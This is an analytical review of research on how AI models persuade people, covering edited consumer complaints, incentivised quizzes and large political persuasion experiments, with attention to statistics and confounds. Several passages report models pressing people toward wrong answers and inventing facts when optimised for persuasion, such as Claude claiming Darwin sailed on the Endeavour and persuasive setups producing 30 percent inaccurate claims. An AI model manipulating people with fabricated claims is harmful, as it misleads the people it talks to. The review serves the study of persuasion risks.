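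The control is again a paraphrase, because models change more than the tester asks for. When Llama 3.3 intensified the persuasion in Modzelewski and colleagues' texts, it also wrote longer sentences ($d$ = 0.88) and used more commas ($d$ = 0.71) and adjectives ($d$ = 0.67).

Checking that a rewrite keeps the original's facts is tedious. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) includes some useful questions for bank complaints. Each asks for a rating of low, medium or high on one property, such as how severe the financial harm is or how clearly the writer alleges a specific error. A tester could rate the original and the rewrite separately and recheck any pair whose ratings differ. The ratings are too coarse to catch a changed date or price, so they can't replace the list of facts.

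The tester should also check that the style changed. A notice rewritten to sound more confident may have no effect simply because readers don't find it more confident. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which studies how wording affects models that review research papers, checks that its rewrites keep the original content and have the intended style.

### How many readers the test needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of readers needed in each is about

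$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of readers' responses and $\delta$ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. The 16 is a rounded version of $2(1.96 + 0.84)^2$. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$, and the 2 is there because both groups' averages contain error.

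Opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 might have a standard deviation of 25 points. A tester would then need $16 \times 625 / 9$, or about 1,100, readers per group to detect a difference of 3 points, and 10,000 per group to detect a difference of 1 point. In the large study that Noels and colleagues cite, a whole message moved attitudes by about 6 points compared with no message. If better wording added a sixth of that, about 1 point, the tester would need 20,000 readers to compare two versions.

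For a yes-or-no outcome, $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average rate. A clinic that wants to detect a rise in attendance from 10 to 12 percent needs about 3,900 people per notice.

Asking readers for their opinions both before and after the message can greatly reduce the number of readers a study needs. If the two answers have a correlation of $r$, the number needed is multiplied by $1 - r^2$, so a correlation of 0.8 cuts 1,100 readers to about 400. But people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it.

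### A million consumer complaints

*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a presentation effect from models. The study began with 1,134,512 complaints about financial firms that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency, between March 2015 and March 2024. A commercial detector estimated the likelihood that a model had helped write each complaint. The share of complaints scoring at least 99 percent rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8 percent in March 2024.

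After ChatGPT's release, firms offered relief in response to 49.3 percent of the complaints that looked AI-written and 39.9 percent of those that looked human-written. Relief meant money or another remedy, such as better account terms. But people who use AI may have different problems from people who don't, so the gap doesn't show that AI helped.

Shin and colleagues dealt with this by using *instrumental variables*. An instrument is something that affects whether people use AI and can affect whether they get relief only through that use. Their instruments were the share of households in the complainant's zip code with internet access and the share of residents there who speak a language other than English at home, both of which predicted AI use. The researchers used the gap between each person's predicted and actual use to correct for hidden differences between users and non-users. They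 also controlled for the month, the state, the financial product, the type of problem, local income and education, and a numerical summary of the complaint's meaning. They estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9.

This estimate assumes that the two statistics affect relief only through AI use. Shin and colleagues point out that firms tell complaint handlers to concentrate on the complaint, and that handlers are unlikely to look up how many people in an area speak Spanish. But people who speak little English at home might have different problems or describe them differently, which could affect relief without AI. The researchers therefore checked 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, when neither statistic could have worked through AI, and found that neither predicted relief.

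That check could only have detected a large violation. The published coefficients imply that moving from an area where everyone speaks English at home to one where nobody does would raise AI use by at most about 3 percentage points. If each use of AI adds 6.9 points to the chance of relief, that increase would raise the relief rate by about 0.2 points. The data from before ChatGPT are compatible with a direct effect of language anywhere from about −1 to +1.5 points. A direct effect as large as the one that is supposed to run through AI would therefore be far too small for the check to detect. The narrow interval around 6.9 doesn't account for this uncertainty.

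The correction also suggested that people who adopted AI would have been slightly less likely to get relief without it. Shin and colleagues conclude that AI acts as an "equalizer", but this is evidence about who adopted AI, not about who gained most from it.

Even if 6.9 points is right, it is the effect of using AI, not of wording alone. A model can suggest a legal argument or remind someone to mention a date. The control for meaning reduces each complaint to 384 numbers, which can't capture every added fact. AI may also have led some people to complain who otherwise wouldn't have. The researchers then ran experiments to hold the complaint itself fixed.

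### Editing complaints for style

Shin and colleagues ran three pilot studies to prepare for their experiments. In one, 216 people read complaints from before 2022 and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer the writer money. Complaints that had led firms to pay averaged 4.75 and the others averaged 4.20, so the ratings loosely tracked the firms' decisions.

In another pilot, 212 people said what they would ask ChatGPT to improve in a complaint. They most wanted clarity, coherence and professionalism, and were less interested in assertiveness or politeness. The researchers then had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints three times, once for each of the three most popular qualities. In the last pilot, 490 people rated the originals and edits, each on a single quality.

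| Quality rated, from 1 to 7 | Originals | Edited versions |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.74 | 5.75 to 5.89 |
| Coherence | 4.69 | 5.69 to 5.80 |
| Professionalism | 4.16 | 5.86 to 5.95 |

Editing a complaint for any one quality raised all three by a point or more. For example, a complaint that ChatGPT had edited only for clarity also came across as far more professional. Any effect of these edits is therefore an effect of general polish, and isn't evidence that clarity in particular helps. None of the pilots tested whether the edits kept the facts the same, which is necessary for attributing an effect to presentation.

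The three main experiments had 1,010 participants in total. Participants imagined handling complaints, read several about different problems, and rated how likely they would be to offer money. The last column gives the average increase in this rating for edited complaints, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Readers | Complaints and edits | Length matched | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
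| Experiment 1 | 301 people | 20 complaints, edited for clarity, coherence or professionalism | No | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| Experiment 2 | 303 graduates who had worked in finance | The same | No | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| Experiment 3 | 406 people who had worked in finance | 50 other complaints, edited for clarity | Yes | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

Three preregistered experiments with the same result make it very likely that the editing helped, but the effect is modest. Assuming a standard deviation of about 1.9, as in an earlier experiment with similar complaints, the increases in ratings correspond to a $d$ of about 0.16 in Experiment 1 and 0.09 in Experiment 3. The median $d$ in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of message choices was about 0.20. However, in the first pilot, complaints that firms had paid were rated only about half a point higher than the others, so even Experiment 3's increase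 of 0.17 points could matter in a borderline case.

The increase fell from 0.31 in Experiment 1 to 0.17 in Experiment 3, where the edits were no longer than the originals. This drop may not be due to length alone, because Experiment 3 also used different complaints, different readers and only one kind of edit. Experiments 2 and 3 had similar readers, but the difference of 0.15 between their results has a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. To measure the effect of length, one experiment would have to randomly assign readers to three versions of the same complaints: the original, a longer edit and an edit of the original length.

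Shin and colleagues think polish works through the peripheral route of the elaboration likelihood model, as a cue that readers use instead of weighing the case. They may be right, but a clear complaint is also easier to weigh. A researcher could separate the two explanations by editing both strong and weak complaints, much as Blankenship and Craig added rhetorical questions to strong and weak editorials. Polish should help both kinds if it is a cue, but if it mainly helps people understand, it should help the strong complaints more and might even make the flaws in weak ones easier to see.

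Nobody in these experiments paid any money, whereas real handlers can look at the customer's account and their employer pays when they say yes. The pilot makes the direction of the effect found in the experiments more believable, but it can't show that polished wording influences firms by the same amount.

### The earlier "alignment" hypothesis

In an earlier version of this research, *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment*, Shin and Kim (2023) offered a more specific explanation, which they called "linguistic feature alignment". In their account, people who write complaints don't know what the reader cares about, so they might write in a very professional style for a handler who mainly wants clarity. A model improves many qualities at once, so it probably improves the one the handler values, even if the writer asked for something else.

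To test the hypothesis, researchers told 400 people who had worked in finance to judge complaints mainly by clarity or mainly by professionalism. Complaints that ChatGPT had edited for a different quality than the one being judged still scored 0.90 to 1.17 points higher than the originals. The hypothesis predicts this result, but it would also occur if the edited complaints were better written overall and readers ignored the instruction. Distinguishing these explanations requires some edits that improve clarity without changing professionalism, and ChatGPT didn't produce any.

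Shin and Kim also found that readers of edited complaints offered more when they gave a higher rating to the quality they had been told to focus on. But a reader who sympathises with a complaint may rate everything about it more highly. The 2026 paper describes only a presentation effect, a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.

The earlier experiments also found much larger effects. One closely resembled the later Experiment 1, with 20 complaints and the same three kinds of edit, but its estimate was 0.74 instead of 0.31. The other questions readers answered may explain the difference. In the experiment that gave 0.74, readers also rated each complaint's clarity, coherence and professionalism, so after the first complaint they knew the researchers were interested in style. In the one that gave 0.90 to 1.17, readers rated style before deciding on compensation and were told to use it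 as their main criterion. This explanation is only a guess, because the participants also differed. Still, a cautious tester would ask about style at the very end or, as in the later pilot, ask different people.

### Maximizers in a quiz with money at stake

The evidence that confident words such as "absolutely" help models persuade comes from a different kind of experiment. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025; the earlier version is usually cited as Schoenegger and colleagues) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10 bonuses. The researchers recruited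 1,242 people.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was pushing 67.5 percent of the time and the answer a person was pushing 59.9 percent of the time. Claude's lead was 3 points when the persuader argued for the right answer and 10 points when the persuader argued for the wrong one. Accuracy was 70.2 percent for people who took the quiz alone, 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answer, and 55.1 percent when Claude argued for the wrong one.

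These are real choices with money at stake, which is a big improvement on imagined compensation. But the experiment compares persuaders, so facts and wording both vary. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote about 14. When Claude had to convince somebody that Darwin did not sail on the *Beagle*, it said that he had sailed on the *Endeavour* and that people mix up the ships because he wrote about beagles. Changing only the wording of a person's shorter message would not have added this made-up argument.

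Liu and colleagues looked for the reason with *mediation analysis*, which splits a total effect into a part that runs through some measured feature and a part that doesn't:

$$\text{total effect} = ab + c'$$

Here $a$ is how much more of the feature Claude's messages contained than people's, $b$ is how strongly the feature goes with compliance among quiz takers who had the same kind of persuader, and $c'$ is the rest of Claude's advantage. For maximizers, $ab$ was 1.5 percentage points, or about a fifth of Claude's advantage. People hedged more than Claude, but neither hedging nor boosters such as "very" predicted compliance. Longer messages seemed to help when the researchers analysed length alone, but when they analysed all the features together, only maximizers still had a clear result.

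The measure of maximizers counts only eight words: "absolutely", "completely", "entirely", "extremely", "fully", "perfectly", "totally" and "ultimately". It leaves out "definitely", which Claude uses repeatedly in the sample chats. If the mediation analysis uses the same scale as the paper's charts, Claude used only about 0.15 more of the eight words per 100 words than people did. Over a whole quiz of ten conversations and about 700 words, that is roughly one extra maximizer, which is unlikely to have changed many answers by itself. It seems more likely that the count partly reflects something else, such as a generally confident manner, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

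Mediation is weaker evidence than random assignment because participants were randomly assigned to talk to Claude, but not to read more or fewer maximizers. A persuader may write "absolutely" when the answer is easy to defend. Compliance can also lead to maximizers, as when a quiz taker says they have been persuaded and the persuader replies that they are absolutely right. In both cases, maximizers would correlate with compliance without causing it.

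The results for a second model, DeepSeek v3, show that the count of maximizers is a poor guide to how persuasive a model is. DeepSeek used them more often than Claude, but on the types of question that both models faced, quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6 percent of the time and Claude 67.2 percent. The mediation analysis again attributes a gain of about 1.6 points to maximizers, but it must also assume that unmeasured features of DeepSeek's messages lowered its result by 4.6 points. This could be true, since the model might combine a helpful manner with poor arguments. But an analysis that can explain either result by adding an unmeasured influence is a weak test. The two models were also tested in separate studies, with different groups of quiz takers.

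A direct test would take Claude's messages, add or delete maximizers, and randomly assign quiz takers to the versions. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed experiments that similarly varied the intensity of the language in other messages, and the average effect was close to zero. Unless a new experiment finds otherwise, the idea that maximizers make models persuasive is a reasonable hypothesis with weak support.

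An effect measured on one message may also not last. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question. Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of these wrong answers, they followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. Liu and colleagues found no such drop for human persuaders. A test that shows each reader a single confident message would miss this drop.

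### Explanations that sound more persuasive

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested whether more persuasive wording changes decisions. Its 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a class or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. Some also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

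This design avoids several problems. All participants saw the same facts in the table, the researchers used only cases where all three explanations supported the same prediction, and the explanations were of similar length. The participants made real judgments with right and wrong answers.

People followed GPT-4o's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none. More persuasive wording did not raise reliance further, and reliance seemed to fall back under the extreme wording, even though the extreme explanations scored clearly higher for persuasive style on automatic measures. These measures included the scoring model that Pauli and colleagues had trained on human judgments of persuasive language.

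Accuracy didn't change significantly between the conditions either, possibly because explanations also made people follow the model more when it was wrong. But by the formula for sample size, an experiment with 80 people per kind of explanation can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. That is more than twice the typical effect of a message choice, so the experiment can rule out a large effect of persuasive wording but could have missed a typical one.

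The extreme explanations also changed many things at once. Marusich and colleagues had asked for a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies", and got texts that addressed the reader as "ladies and gentlemen" and called a 28-year-old manager a beacon of success. If a moderate rise in confidence helps and bombast hurts, this test would not find either effect. They accept that they did not vary persuasiveness alone, and suggest varying content, structure and style separately in future work.

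### Measuring style by counterfactual rewriting

Real messages usually exist in only one version, so when researchers call their results a breakthrough, it is hard to tell whether the wording is inflated or the results are that good. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) separate the two by having a model write other abstracts for the same paper. They gave it only the paper's methods, experiments and results, and asked for abstracts in the voices of 30 characters, from a sleep-deprived PhD student to well-known AI researchers. Each abstract had to be within 15 words of the original's length.

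An LLM judge, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of abstracts for the same paper and chose the one that made stronger claims. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the reward-model formula in preference training. In this model, the chance that one abstract beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, so the judge should pick an abstract that scores one unit higher 73 percent of the time. On the pairs that people also checked, the majority agreed with GPT-4o 88.4 percent of the time, so it seems to be a good judge of how strong a claim sounds.

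Qiu and colleagues scored 8,485 papers submitted to a major machine learning conference. Papers that scored one unit higher had about 25 more citations, even when compared with papers from the same year and subfield that had the same average reviewer rating. The scores had almost no correlation with the reviewers' ratings.

The rewrites make this a good way to measure style, but they don't show how style affects readers. No one randomly assigned readers to the different abstracts. The citations went to the original papers, whose authors chose how boldly to write. Famous authors, for instance, might write more boldly and also be cited more because they are famous. An experiment could use the same rewrites by showing researchers randomly chosen versions of a paper's abstract and recording whether they decide to read the paper.

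It is also hard to call this a measure of pure style, because Qiu and colleagues define stronger rhetoric partly as claiming that the results apply more widely. An abstract that says a method works on images in general makes a different claim from one that says it works on chest X-rays, even when the experiments are the same, and the broader claim may leave readers believing something false.

Two-thirds of the characters used bolder wording than the papers did, and Qiu and colleagues found it hard to get the model to write cautiously. Anyone using a model to produce "neutral" versions of a message should therefore check that they are neutral.

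### Common failures

Four mistakes can ruin a test of wording, and each has a fairly simple remedy.

- Changed facts often slip in as changes of strength, for example when "may be owed a refund" becomes "is owed a refund". The tester should count this as a change and repair the text. Throwing out every failed rewrite can leave only the ones in which the model barely changed anything.
- Added length gives a message room for more reasons. Adjusting for length in the analysis doesn't fully solve this, because the extra words may contain the extra reasons. It is better to write both versions to the same length. If a rhetorical question needs a sentence of its own, the plain version can make the same point as a statement.
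- Bundled edits leave the tester with an effect and no way to know which change caused it. To study confidence and rhetorical questions together, the tester can write four versions: one with both, one with neither and one with each alone. With 550 readers per version, each device still gets a comparison of 1,100 readers against 1,100. Finding out whether one device changes the effect of the other takes about four times as many readers for a difference of the same size.
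- Hypothetical outcomes can change when behaviour doesn't. Where possible, the tester should offer a real choice, such as booking an appointment or giving part of the payment for the study to charity. If only a few people take it up, the test will need thousands of readers, as in the example of clinic attendance.

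## Testing whether information explains the effect better than wording

Models may persuade people mainly by supplying many relevant claims, with the wording adding little. If so, a model that persuades someone to get a flu vaccine succeeds because it mentions how many people flu puts in hospital and how well the vaccine works, and the same facts in dull prose would have worked almost as well. Research on human messages makes this explanation more plausible. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, adding evidence nearly always helped, while most choices about wording had small effects that could be positive or negative.

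### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The largest test of this explanation is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. Its three experiments had 76,977 adult participants in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with one of 19 models. The statements covered 707 issues, and the average conversation had seven turns and lasted nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

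Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each gave it one strategy: presenting facts and evidence, telling stories, pointing to other people who agreed, using techniques from parliamentary debates, drawing out the person's views before arguing ("deep canvassing"), or appealing to the person's moral values ("moral reframing"). The eighth described all six strategies and let the model choose.

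The information prompt worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than the basic prompt.

The researchers also trained models to persuade, using two methods. In the first, they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. The persuading model wrote at least 12 candidates for each reply, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

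| Change | Extra opinion change, in points |
|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of the basic one | 2.29 |
| Next-best prompt instead of the basic one | 1.37 |
| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with developers' own models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
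| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

To look for a common cause, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, meaning the total number of checkable claims in a conversation. This total isn't adjusted for length, so a conversation can score higher just by being longer. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

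The prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. The correlation was 0.77, but its interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because it compares only eight prompts. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the differences in persuasion across all the randomly assigned conditions, and 75 percent among the developers' own models.

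Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. A second model checked the claims online and rated 81 percent accurate overall. But with the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation and 62 percent were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims and 78 percent accuracy with other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, opinions moved by 15.9 points and 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

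This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model asked for ever more facts may run out of reliable ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make facts up, and it became no more persuasive. But that test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

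### What the random assignment can show

Because the researchers assigned prompts at random, the information prompt must have made the conversations more persuasive. But they didn't assign claims at random, and a prompt that asks for facts can change a lot besides the claims. A model listing statistics probably asks fewer questions and sounds more authoritative.

Direct evidence shows that the prompt changes more than the number of claims. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information prompt to newer models. According to an LLM judge, the models then used more sources and numbers than with a plain request to persuade, but made fewer appeals to morals and values. The *Science* article reports no analysis of confident words, rhetorical questions or any other wording, so we can't tell from it how much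 of the prompt's effect came from such changes.

The number of claims seems to explain only part of the reward model's effect. With open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those should have added about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. In the third experiment, with developers' own models, 0.32 extra claims should have added about 0.1 points, but the gain was 0.80. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts and may not apply exactly here, but it would have to be nearly seven times as large to explain the open models' gain.

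The reward model selected between replies to the same prompt. The replies it selected may have had stronger claims, better answers to the participant's objections, or better wording. Researchers could compare them with the rejected replies to see how they differed, then test those differences on readers.

### Messages of the same length

A single message has less room for extra claims than a conversation. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, then surveyed 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Large models were little more persuasive than models with 7 billion parameters.

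In this study, the researchers also measured each message's length, readability, variety of vocabulary, moral language and emotional language, and none of these features significantly predicted persuasiveness. The only significant predictor was whether the model had completed the task, meaning it wrote legible text arguing for the assigned side of the assigned issue. This is evidence against a large effect of moral or emotional wording, but the analysis was exploratory and the wording wasn't randomly assigned.

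The researchers did not count claims, so the study doesn't directly support the information explanation either. After allowing for differences between issues and models, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, while models of the same size differed by only about 1 point. Something in the individual message therefore mattered, and it could have been the facts or the wording. All 720 messages are public, so anyone could count the claims in each one and check whether messages with more claims had larger effects.

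*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested different ways of presenting an argument. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. Participants read a generic message, read one customised to their traits and beliefs, or had a six-turn conversation with the model. In some conversations the model argued directly, while in others it conducted a "motivational interview", asking questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change.

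Opinions moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither customising the message nor discussing it worked clearly better than the generic version. The experiments could detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so any advantage they missed would be small. Motivational interviewing, in which the model offered no new information, was often the weakest method and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes.

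The researchers compared the texts by converting them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The full texts formed a separate cluster for each method, but the clusters overlapped almost completely when GPT-4o reduced each text to a one-sentence summary of its main argument. The methods therefore presented much the same arguments in different ways, and they had similar effects, as the information explanation predicts. However, a one-sentence summary leaves out most of the supporting facts, so two texts could have similar summaries even if one contained three facts and the other twelve.

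The experiments in *Science* did find an advantage for conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. The results may disagree because those conversations were longer than Argyle and colleagues' and had room for more claims, but nobody has compared the two sets of conversations.

An older study shows that texts can differ in style and still persuade equally well. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by Anthropic in which arguments by Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as people's. Claude's arguments were about one school grade harder to read and had a more varied vocabulary. They averaged 12.1 moral words, compared with 9.9 in the human arguments, but their emotional tone was almost identical.

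The study treats 1,251 readers' responses as separate observations, but every word count it reports is a multiple of three, so it seems to have counted each argument once for each of three readers. That would leave only 224 arguments by Claude and 174 by people. The main differences are large enough to hold with this smaller sample, but some of the smaller ones may not be.

Carrasco-Farré does not claim that moral or complex language caused anyone to change their mind. Complexity might have made Claude less persuasive while moral language made up for that, or neither might have had any effect. The study didn't test whether arguments with more moral words were more persuasive.

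### The information prompt on newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments, in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants across both. They prompted seven models to argue about the minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, using either a plain request to persuade or the information prompt from the *Science* study. The table shows how many more people per hundred took the model's side than in a comparison group that had no such conversation.

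| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Overall, the information prompt gave no advantage. The paper's summary describes it as helping Claude and Grok and hurting GPT, but the evidence that it hurt GPT is stronger than the evidence that it helped the other two. GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.6, whereas Claude Sonnet 4's gain of 0.7 points could easily be chance. The later gains for Claude and Grok are larger but also much less certain.

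Chen, Kalla and Le also looked for strategies that might explain these results. GPT-5 mini proposed ten strategies after reading samples of the conversations, and GPT-5.2 rated all 4,790 conversations on each strategy from 1 to 5. A one-point higher rating for sources, evidence and numbers was associated with almost no extra opinion change (0.007 points on a five-point scale), while a one-point higher rating for calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone a representative, was associated with 0.379 points more. Higher ratings for hedging and for rebutting the person's views were associated with less opinion change.

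These are only correlations, and the causation could run the other way. A model is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already agrees, and more likely to rebut someone who doesn't. But the finding on evidence still fits poorly with the information explanation, since we would expect evidence to go with larger changes of opinion.

The two studies' findings may be compatible. Chen, Kalla and Le rated how prominent evidence was rather than counting claims, so a conversation with three striking statistics might score as high as one with twenty. Newer models may also offer plenty of facts without being told to. If so, a prompt asking for facts would add little and might displace other techniques that work. GPT-5 was most persuasive with the plain prompt, when it also used far more calls to action than other models did.

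Earlier comparisons of models with people don't help to choose between the explanations. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no average difference between models and people (Hedges' g = 0.02). The analysis considered the model, the topic and whether the exchange was a conversation, but didn't measure wording or the number of claims. When it considered all three factors together, models did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, which would fit the information explanation. But that result comes from fitting six numbers to 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may not be reliable. Their search also ended in May 2025, before the strongest evidence that models can beat expert persuaders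 appeared.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which models competed with people to persuade 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. The models, which used the information prompt, still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

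The researchers then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. In some conversations, they also limited the AI to human speed and length, so its messages averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds to arrive. The debaters' claim counts in the table are estimates based on the published increase after coaching.

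| Persuader | Words per message | Claims per conversation | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | about 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | about 37 | – |

The restriction removed the AI's entire advantage over the coached debaters. It also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by roughly half as much. Across 13 groups of conversations, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasion. After adjustment for the number of claims, the AI had no clear advantage over people. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

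The total number of claims seems to matter more than the number of claims per word. Multiplying words per message by the average number of turns gives about 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 350 for the restricted one. The restricted AI therefore made more claims per 100 words (about 3.4, against 1.9 for the unrestricted AI) but was still less persuasive.

The study also tested whether confident wording explained the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than people did, and adjusting for all three did not reduce its advantage. This contrasts with the earlier quiz experiment, in which maximizers appeared to explain part of Claude's lead. The result is evidence against those three kinds of word as the explanation, but the experiments didn't test wording more broadly.

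The human persuaders' strategies also did not seem to matter much. In 71 percent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI's advantage over them was 6 points.

But the table also shows that the number of claims can't explain all the differences in persuasion. The restricted AI made about 2.6 times as many claims as the coached debaters. Judging by how much the unrestricted AI gained from its extra claims, the restricted AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points. Instead they tied, and the 95 percent confidence interval rules out an AI lead of more than 1.6 points. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average, or the restriction hurt the AI in some way besides reducing its claims, for example by making people wait. In the whole sample,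 people also seemed slightly more persuasive than AI when they made the same number of claims, but the difference was not quite significant.

The evidence on the number of claims has the same statistical weakness as the evidence on maximizers, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI's speed and length but not how many claims it made. A persuader who makes more claims may also explain them better. The evidence for claims is still much stronger than the evidence for maximizers, because the differences are large and the pattern also holds among human persuaders.

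In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. Since Claude used only one strategy, the experiment can't show whether its facts or its wording caused the increase. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, so strategies that change opinions may not change behaviour.

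### How a pile of claims could work

Even if the number of claims causes the effect, it could do so in several ways. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that each claim might add a little support, or that more claims might raise the chance that one suits the listener. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of them. In the elaboration likelihood model, the number of arguments would then be a peripheral cue, much like polished prose.

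Participants were poor at judging whether claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied, and true and false claims predicted persuasion about equally well. Participants could still have weighed what the claims would mean if true, since few could have checked the facts during a chat.

A follow-up survey five to ten months later gives some evidence that the AI's effect did not come from a cue alone, because the theory predicts that attitudes based on cues fade faster. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI therefore kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did, but this is a weak test because so little of either effect remained.

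### Complaints, quizzes and political conversations

Whether information or wording better explains the effect probably depends on how many relevant claims a persuader can add. In a customer's complaint to a bank, most of the facts are fixed, and a model that adds more may be inventing them. Wording is therefore the more natural explanation for the small gains that Shin and colleagues found when ChatGPT edited complaints, provided the edits kept the facts the same.

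The quiz result is harder to attribute to either information or wording. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude beat human persuaders because it expressed more conviction. Quiz takers could not search the web and knew that their partner's advice might be unhelpful, so they may well have treated confidence as a clue to the right answer. But each question had only two possible answers, and one specific claim, even an invented one, could be enough to decide someone's choice. Claude also wrote about five times as much as the human persuaders did. Counting the claims in the chats would be a good first step towards separating the two explanations.

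The evidence that information explains the effect better than wording is clearest in political conversations, where there is always another relevant fact to mention and most people haven't heard many of them. In the debate-champion study, the AI's advantage over people was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. We would expect this difference if new information accounted for much of the AI's advantage.

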